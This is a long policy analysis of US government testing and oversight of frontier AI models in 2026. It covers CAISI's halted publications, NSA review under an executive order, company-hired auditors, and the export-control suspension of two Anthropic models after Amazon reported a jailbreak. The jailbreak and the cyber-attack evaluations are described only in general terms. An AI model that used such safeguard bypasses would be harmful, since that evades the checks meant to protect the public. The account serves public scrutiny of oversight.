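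Nobody has published the instruction. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied it, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. CAISI's later publications only partly fit the report, because they include several assessments of Chinese models. Transformer reports that earlier, in May, the Commerce Department took down part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not say why.

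Cairncross works in the White House and has no place in CAISI's formal chain of command. A possible explanation for his involvement emerged in October, when The Information reported that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to co-manage the centre about six months before. The source was an unnamed senior Commerce official, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If the official was right, two presidential aides helped run the centre from around April without any public announcement. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, seems to have known or guessed who was in charge, because he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, not to Lutnick, when he objected to the publication halt on 30 June.

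### What CAISI went on publishing

NIST's list of CAISI's publications has three entries on Chinese models since June, as well as guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a task. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too sweeping.

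CAISI finished the first of the assessments of Chinese models on 8 July and released it nine days later. It covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was half a year older. CAISI's summary (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. A later entry on the list covers its successor, GLM-5.3.

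CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. CAISI (2026) describes two main tests. One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earned credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

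The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers called the work preliminary. They noted that the way Kimi K3 was hosted had restricted which tests they could run, and that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

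The most alarming results in the Kimi K3 assessment came from the comparison models, which were American in the network test. To measure the US models' full abilities, the testers had switched off some safeguards that are on in the public versions. The assessment still shows that some American models could carry out most of a network attack, but it does not name them. The GLM-5.2 assessment did name its American comparison models in the summary, but they were from December and February.

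CAISI's list of publications and NIST's wider list of AI news both run to December 2026, and neither includes an assessment of a US model published since June. An order covering only American models could explain this, as could a general order that officials later relaxed for Chinese models. But CAISI published very little of this kind before June either, which weakens the evidence for such an order. The only pre-release test of an American model on the centre's list was conducted jointly with the British institute, when both were called AI Safety Institutes. Most of the 40-odd evaluations completed by May had therefore stayed private without any known instruction from the White House.

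There are ordinary reasons for the difference. A developer that lends the government an unreleased model will expect some confidentiality, while CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model without asking anyone. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results where appropriate. Nobody has produced a report on an American model that CAISI wanted to release, which would be needed to show that officials had suppressed a finding.

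If a reviewer cannot publish its findings, developers can quote its praise and leave out the rest. During the June dispute over its models, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reported. CAISI may well have thought so, but the public heard this from the company under review, when it badly needed a good opinion. The public had no CAISI report to check the claim against.

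CAISI may have narrowed even its assessments of Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship. In 2025, censorship was among the headline findings of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covered another Chinese developer. The key findings on GLM-5.2 do not mention it, and the work on Kimi K3 covered only cyber skills. The change could reflect limited staff or new priorities as easily as political direction.

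### The August change to the department's rules on science

On 19 August 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its scientific integrity policy, the rules meant to protect its researchers from improper pressure. The January 2025 version included commitments not to suppress, delay or alter data, and provided for independent review of scientific methods. The new version leaves these out, according to a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), which draws on NPR reporting. In a second letter, Senator Ron Wyden says the change removed explicit prohibitions on political interference (Senator Wyden's office, 2026).

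Both letters are mainly about official statistics. The department issued the new policy a day after its Census Bureau published a much-criticised report on voting by noncitizens. Neither letter mentions CAISI, but the policy applies to the whole department and its agencies, including CAISI, and Wyden lists NIST among the bodies whose work is at risk. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the change to influence an AI assessment.

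The old policy was still in force in June, when CAISI reportedly received the order to stop publishing, and it does not seem to have helped. A departmental rule gives little protection against a White House official, and a pause justified by national security might not have counted as political interference. The rewrite therefore probably made less difference to CAISI than the wording suggests. Staff did lose a written commitment they could cite if a superior asked them to delay or soften a result.

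Other rules still apply, including the Information Quality Act, which Wyden cites. It requires agencies to maintain the objectivity and integrity of the information they share with the public. The Act could help if a report were distorted, but it would hardly help if a report were never published. Commerce Secretary Lutnick is also unlikely to defend CAISI. According to the Banking Committee's letter, he dismissed the independence of federal statistical agencies as "nonsense" in 2025.

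### Reporting to the White House

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, an unnamed White House official, said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. Reuters relayed the story on 12 October but could not immediately reach the White House or the department.

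The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November. Two former government officials said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. They may have been describing the October plan or a less formal version of it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and no public order or announcement confirms either account. Still, the two reports rest on different sources and agree on the main point.

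An informal line of reporting makes CAISI harder to hold to account. If the president moved the centre openly, there would be a document to read and an official for Congress to question. Under the reported arrangement, Raman and Lutnick remain responsible on paper for a centre that may be taking instructions from someone else. The Associated Press describes CAISI as "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but nothing in its legal position, funding or recent history supports calling it independent.

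### The security case for secrecy

According to the Journal, the June instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That is a serious reason for caution, at least until a developer has fixed the flaws testers find. With similar caution, the June order classified its benchmarking process and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

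This reasoning supports withholding methods and unfixed flaws better than it supports withholding everything. It is also hard to reconcile with the Kimi K3 assessment, in which CAISI publicly reported that a model about to become freely downloadable would attempt cyberattacks unimpeded by its safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whereas an American company can repair or withdraw a closed one. If CAISI could safely publish scores and a general description for Kimi K3, it could probably do the same for an American model once its developer had dealt with the worst problems. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August the White House declined to publish a framework for evaluating models that it had gone through with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, so the companies under review could see how the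 government meant to judge them but outside researchers could not.

Budd accepted much of the security argument. His letter, in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), praises the National Security Agency's expertise and asks for publication only "to the extent possible". He argues that public findings help other researchers build better tests. He also makes a commercial argument, that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He has largely got what he wanted on Chinese models, since assessments of them resumed within three weeks.

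In a letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the changes of leadership, the removal of the company agreements from the website and the reported block on assessments. He also asked how the department would handle the risks of Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director. Representative Lori Trahan, another Democrat, objected to the general direction of policy and said that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

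### Whether closeness to the president helps

The Associated Press reports that some people think moving CAISI closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The prominence is plausible. In Transformer's account of the June dispute over Anthropic's models, the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary, and CAISI played only a marginal role. Its findings might have counted for more if Fall had worked in an office near theirs. Britain's institute has gained influence through its links to the prime minister's office.

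Funding is a weaker argument for closer ties to the White House, because Congress sets CAISI's appropriation. In late June a House committee worked on a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules then allowed. A president's support would help such a bill advance. In November, though, the Associated Press still reported a budget of $10 million, so closer ties to the White House had not yet visibly increased the centre's funding.

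White House officials also disagree about AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash in June between Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. A centre that reports to Cairncross and Kratsios may get their attention, but their rivals may distrust it and could dismiss an unwelcome finding as a move in an internal dispute. The critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No evidence of an altered finding has appeared, but a White House that wants American companies to lead the world in AI would have a motive to interfere, and the reported arrangement would give it the opportunity.

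As in Britain, the testers could brief the country's leaders early without giving them control over publication. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law, which Transformer expects would partly protect it from politics. To prevent another order like the one reported in June, the law would also have to specify who decides what CAISI publishes and on what grounds anyone may withhold a finding.

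## Review by the National Security Agency and the White House

The executive order that reportedly led officials to halt CAISI's publications also created a second government review of frontier models, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the central role. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It belongs to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In September 2026 the White House added another kind of check, an agreement under which developers hire their own outside auditors.

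### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, roughly how useful a model would be to a hacker. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers.

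Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The two sides can choose these partners, which might include banks or operators of power grids. The partners receive the model before the public so that they can strengthen their defences before hackers get hold of it. Earlier drafts set the limit at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

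Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That clause limits only section 3, and the Commerce Department still used export controls against two Anthropic models in the same month.

The order covers only cyber capabilities. As worded, its threshold would exclude a model that could guide a novice through growing a virus but was poor at hacking, so CAISI would have to identify that danger.

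Three departments led the work on the test and the framework, and the order gave other officials only a right to be consulted. The order named fewer people for the designation.

| Official | Building the test and framework | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury secretary | Leads | Not named |
| NSA director, under the secretary of war | Leads | Decides |
| Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, under the homeland security secretary | Leads | Consulted |
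| National cyber director, for the White House chief of staff | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's assistant for science and technology | Consulted | Consulted |
| NIST director, under the commerce secretary | Consulted | Not named |

The order gives the Commerce Department a limited role. NIST's director, who now also runs CAISI, advises on the test but has no listed part in deciding which models count. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body like NIST. The order does not change CAISI's own agreements with developers, so a company may have to deal with two sets of government testers.

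The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA director decides. Read literally, the "determination" in section 3 is the choice of threshold, and the order does not specify who applies that threshold to a particular model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets the order as also giving the director the final decision on each model.

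### Who controls the NSA's review

The president nominates the NSA's director, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the president can dismiss the director without giving a reason. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh this way in April 2025. The director also answers to the secretary of war, and nothing in the order stops the president or the secretary from instructing the director on a designation.

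The officials whom the director must consult include Cairncross and Kratsios, the presidential aides who reportedly helped to run CAISI. If that report is right, a model could go through both government reviews with the same two aides involved in each, which would make the second review worth much less as an independent opinion.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking needs. The NSA has far more money than CAISI, but Congress funds it through an intelligence budget whose details are secret, so outsiders would not notice a cut to model testing.

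Access to an unreleased model depends on the developer's consent, but the NSA can test a model already on public sale without permission. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers cannot opt out of this testing and that the government may or may not tell them the result. The Congressional Research Service expects gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

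An adverse finding has little formal effect, because designation only identifies the models that the government would like to see early. But the label could have commercial value. Nolan reported concern that customers would move from open-weight models to closed ones that looked "government-approved". A developer might therefore lobby for a designation as readily as against it.

The NSA also has interests of its own. It spies on foreign networks and has an obvious use for a model that is good at breaking into them. Three days after the order, the president told the national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own professionals, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA's parent department was also in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Nobody has shown that any of this affected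 a designation, but evidence would be hard to find because the order does not require officials to publish a list of designated models.

### What classification changes

A developer cannot contest a threshold it does not know, and outside researchers cannot check whether the test measures what a real attacker would need. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but under section 5 the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

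Still, there are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A test made up of working attacks would help attackers if it leaked, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and so appear less dangerous. Secrecy can also shield the analysts from pressure, because a company will find it harder to campaign for a looser threshold if it does not know the current one or who proposed it.

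Classification protects the NSA's findings from people without a security clearance, but the officials best placed to apply political pressure generally have one. It therefore protects the findings better from companies than from politicians, and least from companies with friends in the White House. For example, a White House aide who wanted an American company's model to stay below the threshold could ask the NSA to look again at its figures, and the public would probably never hear of the request. Congress's intelligence committees and the Defense Department's inspector general can examine classified work, but they need some reason to look.

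Narrower secrecy, like the kind CAISI and the British institute used for Kimi K3, would preserve much of the benefit. The NSA could publish what kinds of skill it measures and roughly how much skill makes a model "covered", just as examination boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the questions secret.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details when the White House briefed companies three days later. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

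Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Various administration officials will run the reviews, rather than a single agency, which makes it harder to say who would be responsible if a finding disappeared.

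The government reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The advantage is that testers will see something close to what the public will use. But by that stage a developer may have a launch date and customers waiting, which gives it more reason to dispute a serious finding than it would have had months earlier.

Under another reported condition, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and the developer's own employees would have limited use of it. This could close a gap in earlier proposals, because companies often use new models internally before anyone outside has tested them.

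The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. CAISI already tests the Chinese models, so the exclusion matters more for American open-weight developers, who do not know whether they could submit a model or what that would involve.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could enable regulatory capture.

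That warning is still only a suspicion by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Secrecy makes it almost impossible to test, because outsiders cannot see the drafts they would need to compare.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a different objection from Nolan's. He called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" despite the order's clause against licensing. Thierer is formally wrong, since a developer can decline the review and release its model. But a company that depends on federal contracts or export permissions may not feel free to decline, and the unpublished rules make it hard to know what the consequences would be.

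### Federally funded research centres as assessors

The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves no outside party with the technical expertise to catch errors. Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term work for the government.

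Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. Liu bases the arrangement on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud computing services. Under a second recommendation, NIST would publish the criteria a company must meet to become a trusted partner, which would give the Commerce Department a public role.

The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, so the proposal deals well with pressure from industry. It would also give the NSA a better chance of finding its own mistakes.

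Using outside assessors offers less protection from politicians. The Defense Department, the NSA's parent, would choose the assessors and is already a major customer of theirs. A centre that relies on the department for future contracts has a reason to soften its criticism of a designation the department wants. Even so, an official who overruled an assessor would probably leave a written record of the disagreement, which an inspector general or a congressional committee could later find. Under the present arrangement, there may be no such record.

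Liu concedes that putting an assessor between developers and the deciding agencies takes extra time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. Those contracts help more with the expense than with the time. The government has a model for at most 30 days, which must include transferring it to a research centre and checking the centre's results. The centres could save some time by validating the test before a model arrives.

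### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of protection. Each company should have controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers.

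The accord is not legally binding, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force handles the government's follow-up to the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and, with Cairncross, runs its working group on the accord. One of the vice-chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other failures. The task force has no statute of its own, and the president chose its leaders.

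The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, Stan reports, citing Bloomberg.

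### Auditors hired by the companies

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

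Each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board. Neither the accord's four layers nor the December deadlines require the company to show the report to the task force, to CAISI or to the public. A company could disagree with a damning audit and release the model without breaking any published commitment, except perhaps the one to fix the problems it identifies.

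Companies listed on American stock exchanges also choose and pay their financial auditors, under the supervision of a board committee. But after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a public body to inspect the auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Investors can also read the auditor's opinion. The accord has no equivalent protections, so an AI auditor that upsets its client may lose the contract without anyone outside learning why.

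A board committee's independence also depends on who controls its members' seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so even directors with no other tie to the company need his support to stay on the board. A committee of such directors may still do its job conscientiously, but its members cannot easily overrule him.

Auditing controls also differs from testing a model. An auditor might confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without finding out how much help its model would give a hacker. But the accord's controls apply during training, long before the government's 30 days begin, so an auditor with good access inside a company could notice a problem that a government tester, given an almost finished model, would see too late or not at all.

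The auditors are also harder for politicians to influence. The president cannot dismiss them or classify their work simply by putting them under the NSA, as he could with a government testing team. But the accord achieves this independence by leaving the findings with the developers. The task force could reduce that weakness before its 120 days end in February 2027 by asking the companies to send each audit report to CAISI and publish a summary written by the auditor.

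## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The government acted after a warning from Amazon. CAISI, the department's testing centre, has published no assessment of either model.

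### The warning from Amazon

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic also maintains that the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but it is not publicly known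 which official did so or on what evidence.

Amazon researchers then found a narrower jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), which relies on people familiar with Amazon, the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A Politico source, cited by Nolan, said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials on Thursday evening and the next morning.

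At this stage the evidence came from Amazon. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the warning hurt the company, so it had little apparent reason to invent one. The other callers' interests are unknown, and some may compete with Anthropic. Companies will often be the first to find a flaw in a model, and a government should want to hear from them, but a review body independent of industry would treat such a report as a lead and repeat the test itself. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

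### Friday 12 June

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for all users.

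Anthropic says that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. His answer leaves open whether CAISI had examined Amazon's report before the letter went out. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

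Anthropic says CAISI considered both the original safeguards and their replacements extraordinarily strong. The department overrode its own testers if CAISI already held that view of the original safeguards on 12 June, or acted before testing them if CAISI formed the view later. A dated report would show when CAISI reached its view, but officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing at about the same time.

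Anthropic, the company under suspicion, chose the reviewer for the outside check that reached the public. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but talks broke off on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick, asking in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) who had evaluated the models, whether rival models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could resume.

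Mythos came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for organisations on an approved list and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The list held more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos was the version with fewer safeguards, and it presumably returned first because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and it was unclear how Anthropic had met his concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

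The department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users around the world regained access the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the controls on Mythos had also been lifted. But it was still working with the government on when the remaining domestic and foreign Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos.

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. The company had also repeated Amazon's work with other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but a competent tester with Amazon's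 report could probably have checked it within days.

Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, the Miami Herald reported. The public has seen neither the analysis nor the standard that Fable had to meet.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to major new models, help from its staff and a "significant compute allocation". CAISI has little money, so the offer is valuable, but it also makes the testers more dependent on a company they test. Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could discover it. The criteria are sensible, but the company that raised the alarm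 and the company that disputed it are now writing the test for the next such dispute, and no public body makes the final decision on it.

### The legal basis and the lawsuit

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. He cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation fits the order poorly, because the order covered people from every foreign country and identified no military-intelligence use.

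It is unclear whether using Fable even counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users only exchange text with the model and never receive its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's position is stronger for any foreign employees of Anthropic who handle the weights directly.

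The department could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has often complained about. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. The same regulations exempt ordinary compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the original code from it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

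No court has ruled on the suspension. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, its law firm confirmed in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). With no ruling against it, the department can send the same kind of letter again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

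### The security case and Anthropic's answer

Anthropic had warned that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. The government saw Fable as a Mythos-class model with safeguards, and a trusted company had just shown a way to bypass them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made this case on 13 June, relaying what he had heard from people inside and outside the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon.

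Officials were also worried about who already had access. Weeks earlier they had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off the company's access when asked. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic says officials never raised this suspicion with it.

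Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. It added that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that recalling models by this standard would stop nearly all new releases. A source close to the company denied to Axios that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem.

Both sides accept that Amazon found a way past a safeguard and that Anthropic kept Fable running on Friday when officials wanted it withdrawn. They disagree about how much extra help the jailbreak gave an attacker, the kind of question CAISI and the British institute exist to answer. As worded, the order barred the British testers from trying to answer it, because they are foreign persons.

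### The suspicion of retaliation

Many people suspected another motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work.

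Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin as writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Neither ruling concerned the June export order.

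Some evidence suggests that ill feeling carried over. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). After the shutdown, an administration official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that those who had given it another chance felt "screwed". The poorly fitting legal basis and the lack of written evidence are also what one might expect if officials had decided on the outcome first. The civil liberties group EFF treats the order as a continuation of the Pentagon's campaign.

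There is also a good deal of evidence against retaliation. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection. Relations had improved since April, when Anthropic worked with security agencies on the release of Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out, because of who had access to Mythos. Gizmodo notes that the Post belongs to Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos. An official told Axios that no rival model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order named only one company. OpenAI also had to put a model through government reviews that month. The department gave up its most powerful means of pressure within 18 days.

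The hostility probably made officials quicker to assume the worst and Anthropic slower to take them seriously. No public evidence proves that the suspension was meant as punishment. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare" or "extreme national-security hawkery".

### What an established review process would have changed

Under an established process, Amazon would have sent its report to a designated body, which could have repeated the test on Fable and rival models over the weekend. Anthropic would have received the evidence in writing and been able to respond. The new filter might have been enough if the jailbreak proved minor. If it proved serious, the government would have had a finding to show Congress, the courts and the allies whose hospitals and companies lost the model overnight.

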